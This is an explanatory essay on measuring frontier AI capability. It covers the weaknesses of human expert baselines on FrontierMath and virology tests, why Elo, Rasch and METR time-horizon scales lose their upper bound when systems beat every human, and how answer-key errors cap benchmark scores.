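Epoch AI found problems with both human figures. The combined score gives people up to eight attempts where the model had one. The average is too harsh on people because no team had a specialist in all four advanced subjects (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory). Epoch AI settled on 20% to 30% as the fair range for the contest. In any case, the Wilson interval for five successes on 23 items runs from 10% to 42%, which includes all of these figures.

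The attempt to extend the baseline to all of FrontierMath was less successful. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of the benchmark. Reweighting by difficulty raised the team average to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, although it scored 19% when measured on the full benchmark, and Epoch AI doubted the method. If the adjustment inflates human scores by the same proportion, the human range falls to 15% to 27%. Results from one afternoon can therefore support a "human baseline" anywhere from 15% to 52%.

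The short time limit probably hurt the teams' performance, and the modest pay may have too. Each team had about 12 minutes per problem, or just under an hour of combined working time across its members, for problems that can take a specialist days. Contestants who answered a survey spent a mean of 40 minutes on their favourite problem. First prize was $1,000, or $200 to $250 per person if a team shared it equally, and participants without a prize received $150. Nobody ran the contest again with a longer limit or larger prizes, so the size of either effect is unknown.

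The pool of experts was also so small that problem writers and contestants overlapped. The organisers had to drop a twenty-fourth problem because its author was among the contestants.

### Virologists on their own ground

The Virology Capabilities Test is more specialised still. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work, and many depend on knowledge that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the test, reports an expert average of 22.1%, against 43.8% for OpenAI's o3. The virologists answered questions matched to their own specialities, and o3 outscored 94% of them on the same questions.

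Experts averaged only 22% on questions in their own field, probably in large part because of the scoring. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a response counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. If a virologist judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, independently, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22%. By the same calculation, o3's 43.8% corresponds to 87% per statement. So although o3's score is about twice the experts' average, its accuracy per statement might be only nine points higher.

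The "expert level" depends on which questions are asked. OpenAI reports an average human baseline of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that did much of the work on the Virology Capabilities Test. One possible reason this baseline is higher than that test's is that test makers can write such questions with a single right choice, which makes each one easier to get fully right.

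Zhang et al. report that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Virologists normally ask colleagues for help, so they might well do better if they were allowed to, or if they had a working day. Under the same rules, experts averaged 31.0% on a companion test about human pathogens and 32.5% on one about molecular biology.

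The test makers matched questions to people, which let them compare the model with each virologist on equal terms but meant that nobody took the whole test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this caveat about the pathogen test, whose human reference score comes from expert-specific subsets. A model's score on the full set is not quite the same measurement as the average of many people's scores on different subsets. Only comparing the model with each person on that person's own questions avoids the mismatch.

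Some experts answer very few questions. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored every expert on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests. On a fourth test, World Class Bio, it outscored all but one expert, who had answered only two questions. Someone who gets 30% of such questions right will get two out of two about one time in eleven, so this exception is very weak evidence that any human knows more than the model.

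SecureBio's term for outscoring every tested expert, "100th percentile", is easy to misread. If a model beats everyone in a random sample of 30 experts, up to 9.5% of such experts might still beat it, by the same calculation as for a system that fails every problem. With ten experts, the limit is 26%. If the 30 experts had similar training, they provide less information than 30 independent experts would, so the limit is higher than 9.5%.

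### How current models compare

| Baseline | Human score | AI score at the time | AI score in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA, specialists in their own field | 65% (74% without acknowledged errors) | 39% | 94.1% on the Diamond subset (Claude Mythos 5) |
| FrontierMath contest, teams with 4.5 hours | 19% average, 35% combined | 22% (o4-mini) | 87% on all of Tiers 1–3 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, matched questions | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) | about 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

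The GPQA score for 2026 comes from R&D World. It allows only a rough comparison with the experts' 65%, which is for the full set of questions. The FrontierMath score, from The Decoder, is for the corrected benchmark, which includes many problems the contestants never saw. The virology score is from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

A score of 87% on FrontierMath is far above even the generous human baseline of 52%, so despite the dispute over the baseline, current systems clearly beat teams of able mathematicians given an afternoon. The contest can't show whether they beat the right specialist given a free week, and at least one person, the author, has presumably solved each problem.

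*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds that models have repeatedly gone from well below an expert baseline to matching or passing it in one to two years. A vague baseline is most misleading during that period, when the AI's score is within the human range.

### The recommended standard and the rarest skills

Wei and colleagues (2025) set out recommendations for human baselines, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) adopts many of them in its standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI. Testers should choose the number of participants with a power calculation, which gives the sample needed for a good chance of detecting a difference of a stated size. They should recruit experts without favouring one kind, and report who those experts were. They should give people and AI systems comparable questions and use the same statistics and error bars for both. Participants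 also need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard.

Practice falls short of this, even where participants are plentiful. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports on 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the STREAM standard and found that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

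Details such as pay matter because poorly motivated experts can set a low baseline, which makes an AI system look more capable, and more dangerous, than it is. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave biologists with a PhD or similar industry experience up to five hours for each laboratory-related programming task and paid them $200 per finished task. A biologist who took the full five hours earned $40 an hour, and one who worked faster earned more per hour. In the sample report that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate good practice, experts earn $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores.

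Getting an adequate sample is much harder. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the tester needs about 34 experts for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between their average and a model's score, and about ten to detect a 10-point difference. But if the experts' results have a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand of them provide only as much information as 3.3 independent ones, so no sample of such experts would be large enough.

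In research mathematics, it is hardly conceivable to find 34 people who could try to solve the same problem, perhaps for weeks. For First Proof's second batch, it took several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem, and they only had to read solutions.

*DeepFact* (2026) ran into the same problem in less obscure subjects. Its organisers asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports on topics close to their own publications. The specialists were right only 60.8% of the time on claims whose status the organisers had already established. This strongly supports asking several experts about each claim, but the paper describes that as impractical because expertise is so fragmented.

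McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to leave out a human baseline if it would cost too much, break the law or create a safety risk, or if it would be uninformative because AI systems are already far ahead. The developer then has to explain the omission and offer another point of comparison. One option is to have a panel of experts agree, over several rounds, on the score that would worry them. That score doesn't measure what people can do, and a panel that overrates its own profession will set it too high. Another option is to compare the new model with existing ones, but a dangerous absolute level of capability may go unnoticed if each model looks only slightly better than the last.

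The rarity of a skill justifies measuring only a few experts, but it excuses almost none of the other problems with these baselines. A tester with two experts can still easily report their training, time limit, pay and both scores. The tester can't honestly label the average "expert level" without further explanation. Uplift trials, which compare people who have AI help with people who don't, also use these expert scores for comparison, so an unclear baseline can make their results misleading too.

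### Solving time as a substitute

If nobody else can take the test, the time a problem's author took to solve it is at least a record of a human doing the problem. First Proof's difficulty estimates could rest on such times. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times people on set tasks, whereas a mathematician looking back on a proof has to decide when the work began and whether to count time spent on a different version of the question.

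This is also a biased sample of one. Contributors could offer only questions they had answered, so the record leaves out the time of anyone who tried for a year and gave up. An author's earlier work can also shorten the time. Abouzaid and colleagues note that the second problem in the batch resembled one its author had already solved and published, and three of the four AI systems solved the new one by adapting the published proof. If the author did something similar, the time spent on the new problem would leave out most of the thinking behind it.

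Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has some evidence on how well human solving time predicts difficulty for AI. Meta gave four AI models ten attempts at each task in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, labeled easy, medium or hard by how fast human competitors solved them. The models solved 43% to 64% of the easy tasks, but three of the four had a higher success rate on hard tasks than on medium ones. Meta fairly concludes that the labels don't always match what is difficult for AI, but the reversal is slight, and each of those three models solved exactly one of the eight hard tasks. Human speed did separate the easy tasks from the rest, but there were too few successes to tell whether it also separates medium from hard.

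Evaluators can only guess how long an expert would need to solve a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI collected such guesses for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark that began with 14 unsolved problems from professional mathematicians. Each contributor guessed how long the mathematician most capable of solving the problem would have to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of success. The shortest guess was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years.

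The mathematicians generally stressed that these guesses were "quite possibly, no better than noise". The question was hard because it concerned the best person in the world for the job, whose ability depends more than anyone else's on the size of the field, and because it required a probability that nobody could measure without several copies of that person. Epoch AI thinks the wide range is still slightly informative.

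How well the guesses rank problems by difficulty depends on how noisy they are. We can take the middle of the shortest answer as two weeks and of the longest as five and a half years, a ratio of about 140. If guesses are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction, the longer guess will belong to the harder problem about 94% of the time. For two guesses that differ by a factor of three, this falls to 63%, not much better than a coin toss. But the width of the range can't show that the errors are as small as a factor of ten, because guesses unrelated to the truth could also range from weeks to years.

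Solutions would provide some evidence about the guesses. If the first three of the 14 problems solved were the three with the shortest guesses, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 364. But if AI systems solved them, the result would link the guesses to what AI finds difficult and would not show how long a human would have needed.

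## Why do rating scales fail above the best humans?

A human baseline gives testers a single point of comparison for an AI system. A rating scale is meant to place every person and machine on the same line to show how far apart they are. Testers can build one from percentile ranks, head-to-head contests, or a joint estimate of each competitor's ability and each item's difficulty. These methods all work reasonably well while a system both wins and loses against people, but once it always wins, the results put no upper limit on its rating.

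### Percentiles in a group of ten

A system's percentile rank is the share of a reference group that it outscores. In a group of ten thousand people, each person accounts for a hundredth of a percentile point. In a group of ten experts, each accounts for ten points, so a system can rise from the 80th percentile to the 90th because one expert performed badly. A system that outscores all ten experts is at the 100th percentile, or at the 91st if the tester counts it as an eleventh member of the group. Its percentile can't rise any further, so a system that narrowly beats the best expert gets the same percentile as one that doubles that expert's score.

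A tester can still rank a system above the best human by fitting a bell curve to the human scores, but the rank is unreliable. Suppose ten experts average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a system scores 70%. That is four standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve about one person in 32,000 would score that high. If the field has only thirty specialists, that figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from observed scores. A curve with the same standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom) gives one in 560, and ten scores are too few to show which curve is right. Even if the bell curve were correct, a standard deviation measured on ten people is so uncertain that the answer could be anything from one in 70 to one in 300 million.

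### One formula for contests and exams

Chess players don't need a large reference group, because they rate one another from their games. Elo ratings in their usual modern form, and the Bradley-Terry model that statisticians use for the same purpose, give each competitor i a rating θ_i and assume that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)).

Only the difference between two ratings matters. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1.

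Some chatbot leaderboards use the same method, with people voting on which of two systems gave the better response. Wang points out that this loses information. The gap between two similar systems on such a leaderboard reflects their results against all the other systems as well as against each other.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, replaces the opponent with a question. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a person or system with ability θ_i solves an item of difficulty b_k with probability

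P(i solves k) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_i − b_k)).

Solving an item therefore counts as beating it. In both cases the analyst usually looks for the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of ratings that makes the observed results most probable.

### An undefeated machine

Suppose each pair of three human players, A, B and C, plays 15 games without draws. A beats B by 10 to 5, B beats C by 10 to 5, and A beats C by 12 to 3. These results fit the Elo formula exactly. If C has 2,000 Elo points, B has 2,120 and A has 2,240.

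Now a machine plays ten games against each of them and wins all 30. The table shows how probable that result would be at various machine ratings, with the human ratings held fixed.

| Machine's rating | Lead over A | Chance of winning all 30 games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,240 | 0 | 0.0002% |
| 2,640 | 400 | 18% |
| 3,040 | 800 | 84% |
| 3,440 | 1,200 | 98% |
| 3,840 | 1,600 | 99.8% |

The chance of 30 straight wins keeps rising with the machine's rating, so no finite rating fits the results best. Statisticians call this separation, because the results divide the competitors into a side that always wins and a side that always loses. A rating below about 2,540 would make 30 straight wins less than 5% likely, so the machine is probably at least 300 points stronger than A, but the games set no upper limit.

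An analyst can get a finite rating by adding a prior, which is an assumption about plausible ratings made before seeing the games, or a penalty on extreme ratings, which has the same effect. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on the human average of 2,120. After the 30 wins, the machine's most plausible rating is about 2,600 if the prior's standard deviation is 200 points, 2,790 if it is 400, and 2,990 if it is 800. The machine's estimated lead over the best human therefore ranges from 350 to 750 points for the same games, depending on the standard deviation the analyst picked.

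More wins against people don't settle a machine's rating. With the middle prior, a machine that wins all 300 of its games gets about 3,120 points, and its rating would keep rising with each further win. Adding stronger machines to the tournament doesn't help by itself either, because every competitor gets a finite rating only if, for every way of splitting the field into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other.

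The Rasch model assigns infinite ability to a system that solves every item, an ability of minus infinity to one that solves none, and infinite difficulty to an item that nobody solves. Analysts commonly remove such cases before fitting the model. On FrontierMath Erdős, where only GPT-6 Astra solved anything in the official run, that removes the other four systems and 66 of the 68 problems. The remaining two problems must then be removed as well, because the only remaining system solved both, and this leaves no data for fitting the model.

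### A scale marked in human hours

METR avoids part of this problem by measuring each task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a system completes with 50% success. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and a program scores them.

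Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically collected about four human attempts at each task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each system's successes and failures:

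P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic formula again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). When β = 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The task difficulties come from people, so a task that defeats every AI system still has a finite place on the scale. But a system that solves every task has no finite rating, because the likelihood keeps rising as h grows, just as it did for the undefeated chess machine.

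METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR timed were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but little context for each task. A new hire or freelancer could finish a two-hour task in two hours, while somebody who already knew the code might be much faster. The time-horizon scale therefore compares systems with competent newcomers, and a system can score high on it without having passed the best human at anything.

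METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded its task suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which should take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. Based on tasks with both measured and estimated times, METR thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labeled 16 hours could take only four.

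Such errors don't cancel out at the top of the scale, because the tasks with the longest labels tend to be those whose length someone overestimated. METR tried to correct for this and found that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading system, might fall by 25% to 40%, though it stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the study limited human attempts to eight hours and used only the successful ones to estimate a task's length. A task that most people failed therefore looks only as long as it was for the few who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for the failures raises the estimated time horizons by 28% to 47%.

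For tasks beyond the best humans, the unit itself runs out, and only guesses remain, like the ones mathematicians made for open problems.

### How the upper limit runs away

The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs a mix of tasks that a system can solve and tasks that it can't, to set lower and upper bounds on the system's ability. As systems improve, the tasks they can't solve run out first. The table shows this in METR's estimates, which are all in hours. The first four are from January 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is METR's from March, and its interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

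| System | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 |

The lower limit stays at roughly half the estimate throughout. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends on the curve's assumed shape where there is no data. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, which left five unsolved tasks to lower the curve at those lengths.

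METR computes these intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. A simplified version shows how the upper limit can become infinite. Suppose a system always fails three of 19 long tasks and solves everything else. A random resample of 19 long tasks includes none of the three failures 3.8% of the time, and the fitted horizon is then infinite. A 95% interval leaves only 2.5% of resamples above its upper limit, so that limit is infinite too. With five failures, a resample includes none of them only 0.3% of the time, and the upper limit stays finite.

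Adding long tasks helps for a while. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on METR's older suite, which had 14 tasks of at least eight hours, and 2.3 times the estimate on its larger suite, which had 31. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger suite nearly saturated less than a month after METR announced it.

The choice of statistical method also matters more near the top of a suite. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalized large values of β, which made every fitted curve a little flatter than the data warranted. A strong system succeeds at most of the task lengths in the suite, and a flatter curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore lengthened the horizons of the best systems, and removing it cut recent ones by up to 20%.

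In another check, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This improved the model's record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. The curve no longer had to flatten to account for occasional mistakes on easy tasks, so it dropped more steeply on long tasks. When METR instead left out the tasks it had published, the horizon fell to just over seven hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

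METR has been open about the limits of its measurements. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Since 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Its full title includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that, on the new chart, systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that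 take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. No task in the previous suite was that long, so the week-long estimate can be no more accurate than the human times for the new tasks.

The update also included work that depends on judgment, where people are still ahead. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single scale for all abilities would hide this, because a system can be too far up the scale to measure on tasks that a program can check and still be below people on tasks that need a human judge.

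### Scales that link easy tests to hard ones

When a test becomes too easy for a system, the system can take a harder one, and an analyst can put both tests on one scale using the scores of systems that took both. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for many benchmarks at once with a form of item response theory.

Suppose all the items within a test are equally difficult. System 1 gets 50% on an easy test, and system 2 gets 90%. On the logistic scale, 50% means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9, so system 2 leads by ln 9, or 2.2 units. On a hard test, system 2 gets 10% and system 3 gets 50%, another lead of 2.2 units. System 3 is then 4.4 units above system 1, although the two never took the same test. The model predicts that system 1 would score 1.2% on the hard test.

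Every rating above the link depends on system 2's results. If system 2 had seen some of the hard items in training and scored 20% on them instead of its true 10%, system 3's measured lead over it would shrink from 2.2 units to 1.4. With many overlapping systems and tests, an error in one link distorts the ratings less.

The order of the systems usually survives this kind of linking. The pace of change survives in the scale's own units, and researchers use the index to measure it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic from November 2026, which found progress on the index since October 2025 to be about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

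The scale loses its human anchor at the top. Suppose people also average 50% on the easy test, which puts them level with system 1. The model predicts that they too would score 1.2% on the hard test, but its estimate of how much harder that test is comes from AI systems alone. If specialists with a free month would score 30%, they would be 0.8 units behind system 3 on that test, but the scale would show a gap of 4.4. To correct the figure, someone would have to find such specialists and give them the month. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the index to an outside measure such as human time, but the result is harder to interpret.

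Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that benchmarks can show whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. Such claims require an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Lewis argues that benchmarks rank systems roughly correctly but can't show how much better one is than another.

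Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's own data that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They see no reason to assume that longer tasks are free of similar stretches, where difficulty barely changes or rises sharply with length.

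Even so, the growth trend in METR's time horizons does not depend heavily on the human times used to measure them. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to human time, and after rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons. ErnestScribbler reached a compatible result by varying the human times. An error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler could not test for.

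The choice of tasks affects the estimated pace of progress more. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks made older systems look weaker and recent ones stronger. The claim that progress is exponential is therefore better supported than any particular doubling time, and both are much better supported than the claim that a system now matches a week or a month of human work.

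Some tests avoid the ceiling altogether. Epoch AI recommends optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster, because a human result can serve as a reference point without being the highest possible score. A system that beats the human result still gets a finite score, such as the number of seconds saved, and a better system can score higher.

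## How do we know the answer key is right?

Harder problems can show where strong systems fail, but their reference answers are also harder to check. A key error is a fault in a problem or its reference answer that causes a right response to be marked wrong or a wrong one to be marked right. Any teacher would notice a key error in school arithmetic, but the person best able to notice one in a research problem is often the person who made it.

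### From 5% to 42%

FrontierMath has the best-documented history of such errors. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before the launch in November 2024, and Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random subsample. Besiroglu and colleagues reported errors needing correction in about one problem in twenty, about the same rate as in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labeled photographs. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives a slightly higher estimate of 7% for the original release, counting fatal ambiguities and faults in the checking programs as well as wrong answers. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but assumed, to be safe, that 10% had them.

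The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists some repairs made in January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grading program, and regrading gave credit to five GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 entries that had solved it. Another had a faulty statement. In a third case, the answer key for a public sample problem matched the intended problem rather than the printed one, which several models had solved correctly.

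On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. The counts below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
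| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI changed or dropped 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems, or 42%. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a Substack post about the correction, lists lost minus signs, off-by-one counts, and right answers copied wrongly into the checking code. The post gives no source for this list, but it is plausible, because when a program compares responses with one exact number, a single lost sign in the answer key makes it reject correct responses.

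The correction also undermines an earlier conclusion about what AI could not do. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its runs and found that models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. It estimated that repeated runs might bring this to 70%, allowed another 10% for errors, and judged the remaining 20% to be out of reach for the models of the time. But the version 2 counts imply that at least 118 of those 290 problems needed correction or removal, so nearly all of the 125 unsolved problems could have been flawed. Some of the flawed problems were probably among the 165 solved, because models can get credit on a flawed problem by guessing what its author meant, but the 20% estimate still had little support.

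### A ceiling that error bars don't show

Let e be the share of items with key errors, a the system's success rate on sound items, and c the share of flawed items on which it gets credit anyway. The measured score is then

s = (1 − e)a + ec.

If a correct solution never produces the wrong answers in the key, then c = 0 and a perfect solver (a = 1) can score at most 1 − e. With errors in 42% of items, it would score 58%. On the old Tier 4, where 19 of 50 problems needed work, it would score 62%.

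The standard error doesn't reflect mistakes in the answer key, because it is calculated only from the marks, and a zero looks the same whether the system or the key was wrong. The perfect solver's score of 58% has a standard error of 1.6 points on 1,000 items and 0.16 points on 100,000, so adding items only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

If a system earns no points on flawed items (c = 0), it loses e × a points, so the strongest systems lose the most. On a test where 42% of items are flawed (e = 0.42), two systems that solve 90% and 70% of sound items would score 52% and 41%. Their order stays the same, which fits the similar rankings that Epoch AI saw before and after the correction. But the gap shrinks from 20 points to under 12, so a tester needs about three times as many items to detect it.

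### Did the new key cause the rise on Tier 4?

Epoch AI's announcement of version 2 gives no before-and-after scores for individual systems, but other sources provide them for two. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems (12.5%) on the old version. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which relays Epoch AI's data, gives it 19.5% on the new one. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician had solved 23 of the 48 (47.9%) in May 2026, and *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* reports that it scored roughly 75.6% on the version 2 leaderboard.

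| System | Old Tier 4 | Version 2 | Version 2 score × 0.62 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro | 12.5% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| AI co-mathematician | 47.9% | 75.6% | 46.9% |

The last column shows the scores the ceiling formula predicts for the old test if flawed problems earned no credit. The predictions are within about a point of the real scores for both systems. That is a little closer than we should expect with such small numbers, and the January regrading appears to have credited GPT-5 Pro with a seventh problem, which would make its score 14.6%. Still, a system near the bottom gained 7 points and one near the top gained 28, as the formula implies.

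Sampling error can't explain the larger gain. The May score of 23 out of 48 has a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% Wilson interval of 34% to 62%. The same system's June score fell outside that interval.

The new answer key is enough to explain the AI co-mathematician's higher score. All seven removed problems were private, leaving 41 private problems. If the system had earned nothing on those seven, removing them would raise its score from 48% to 56%. To reach 31 of 41, it would then have had to gain eight of the twelve corrected problems, or 67%. That is plausible, because it scored about 77% on the roughly 30 problems that Epoch AI did not change.

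GPT-5.5's result is less clear-cut. The Decoder gives its score on version 2 as about 75%, and the Substack post gives about 72.5%. The only earlier figure for comparison is 39.6%, or 19 of 48, which LLM Reference lists for GPT-5.5 Pro without recording who ran the test. Starting from 19, the model would need to gain at least eleven of the twelve corrected problems to reach 72.5%, but it had solved only about 63% of the untouched ones. At that rate, the chance of getting eleven or more is about 3%. The corrected keys could just about explain the whole rise, but chance variation between runs or a different test set-up probably contributed.

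The progress between generations of models is clear even after allowing for errors in the answer key. Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10%. Dividing that score by 0.62 to account for the errors raises it to at most 16%, compared with 88% for Claude Fable 5 in June.

### Why second reviews found so little

The first estimate of 5% came from a random subsample, but an unlucky draw is very unlikely to explain why it was so low. Suppose the second reviewers had looked at only 20 problems. If 42% of all problems had errors that every reviewer would catch, a sample with at most one error would turn up about once in 3,500 tries. The reviewers either overlooked most of the errors or used a narrower definition of an error, and probably did both. The benchmark was also still growing, so later problems may have had a higher error rate.

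Reviewers report only the errors they notice. If e is the true share of flawed items and d is the chance that a reviewer catches a given flaw, the reported rate will be about e × d. Taken at face value, a reported rate of 5% and a true share of 42% imply that d was about one in eight. That is low but not absurd for problems that can take a specialist several days. A reviewer with a few hours will check that the argument looks sensible but seldom redo the computation, and so can easily miss a lost sign.

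Two reviewers who work separately make it possible to estimate how much both have missed. Biologists do something similar to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a test contains N errors. Reviewer A finds a of them, reviewer B finds b, and m errors are on both lists. A's detection rate is a/N. Among the errors that B found, A caught m out of b, which should be about the same rate if the two reviewers' successes are unrelated. Setting a/N equal to m/b gives

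N = ab/m.

If reviewer A finds 40 errors and reviewer B finds 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30/12 = 100. Together they have found 58 different errors, so about 42 remain. A small overlap means each reviewer is missing many errors.

The method, called capture-recapture, breaks down when both reviewers find the same errors easy. Imagine 150 errors, of which 50 are slips that each reviewer catches 80% of the time. The other 100 rest on something that most people in the subfield believe, and each reviewer catches those 10% of the time. Each reviewer then finds 40 + 10 = 50 errors. They have 32 slips and one deeper error in common, so the estimate is

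50 × 50/33 ≈ 76,

about half the true number. It is also only slightly more than the 67 errors they have already found, so the organisers would conclude, wrongly, that they were nearly finished. In a field with five specialists who trained together, there may be nobody to ask who doesn't share the same blind spots.

The estimate is also unreliable when the counts are small. If one expert finds five errors and another finds four, an overlap of one gives an estimate of 20 errors, and an overlap of two gives 10. With no overlap, the formula gives no estimate.

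The estimated number of flawed problems depends heavily on how many of the same problems two reviews flag. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a team based mainly at Yale, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. One was CritPt, a set of 70 research-style challenges. The team could find suitable experts for 56 of them, and the audit found faults in 21. Anthropic had separately obtained corrections to 31 of CritPt's problem statements. If those were spread evenly, about 25 fell among the same 56. If 20 challenges were on both lists, the estimate would be about 26 flawed challenges in all, but if only 12 were, it would be about 44. The paper reports the 21 and the 31 but not how many challenges were on both lists.

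The formula also treats every reported error as real. In the same project, two physics PhD students independently judged 196 cases in which a benchmark had marked a model wrong. They disagreed on 56 of them (29%) about whether the fault lay with the benchmark, the grading or the model. In 53 of those disagreements, one student considered the item itself defective and the other didn't. A third reviewer settled each dispute. All the reviewers had also seen an AI-written preliminary review of the case, which was another way they could all make the same mistake.

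### What an AI auditor finds

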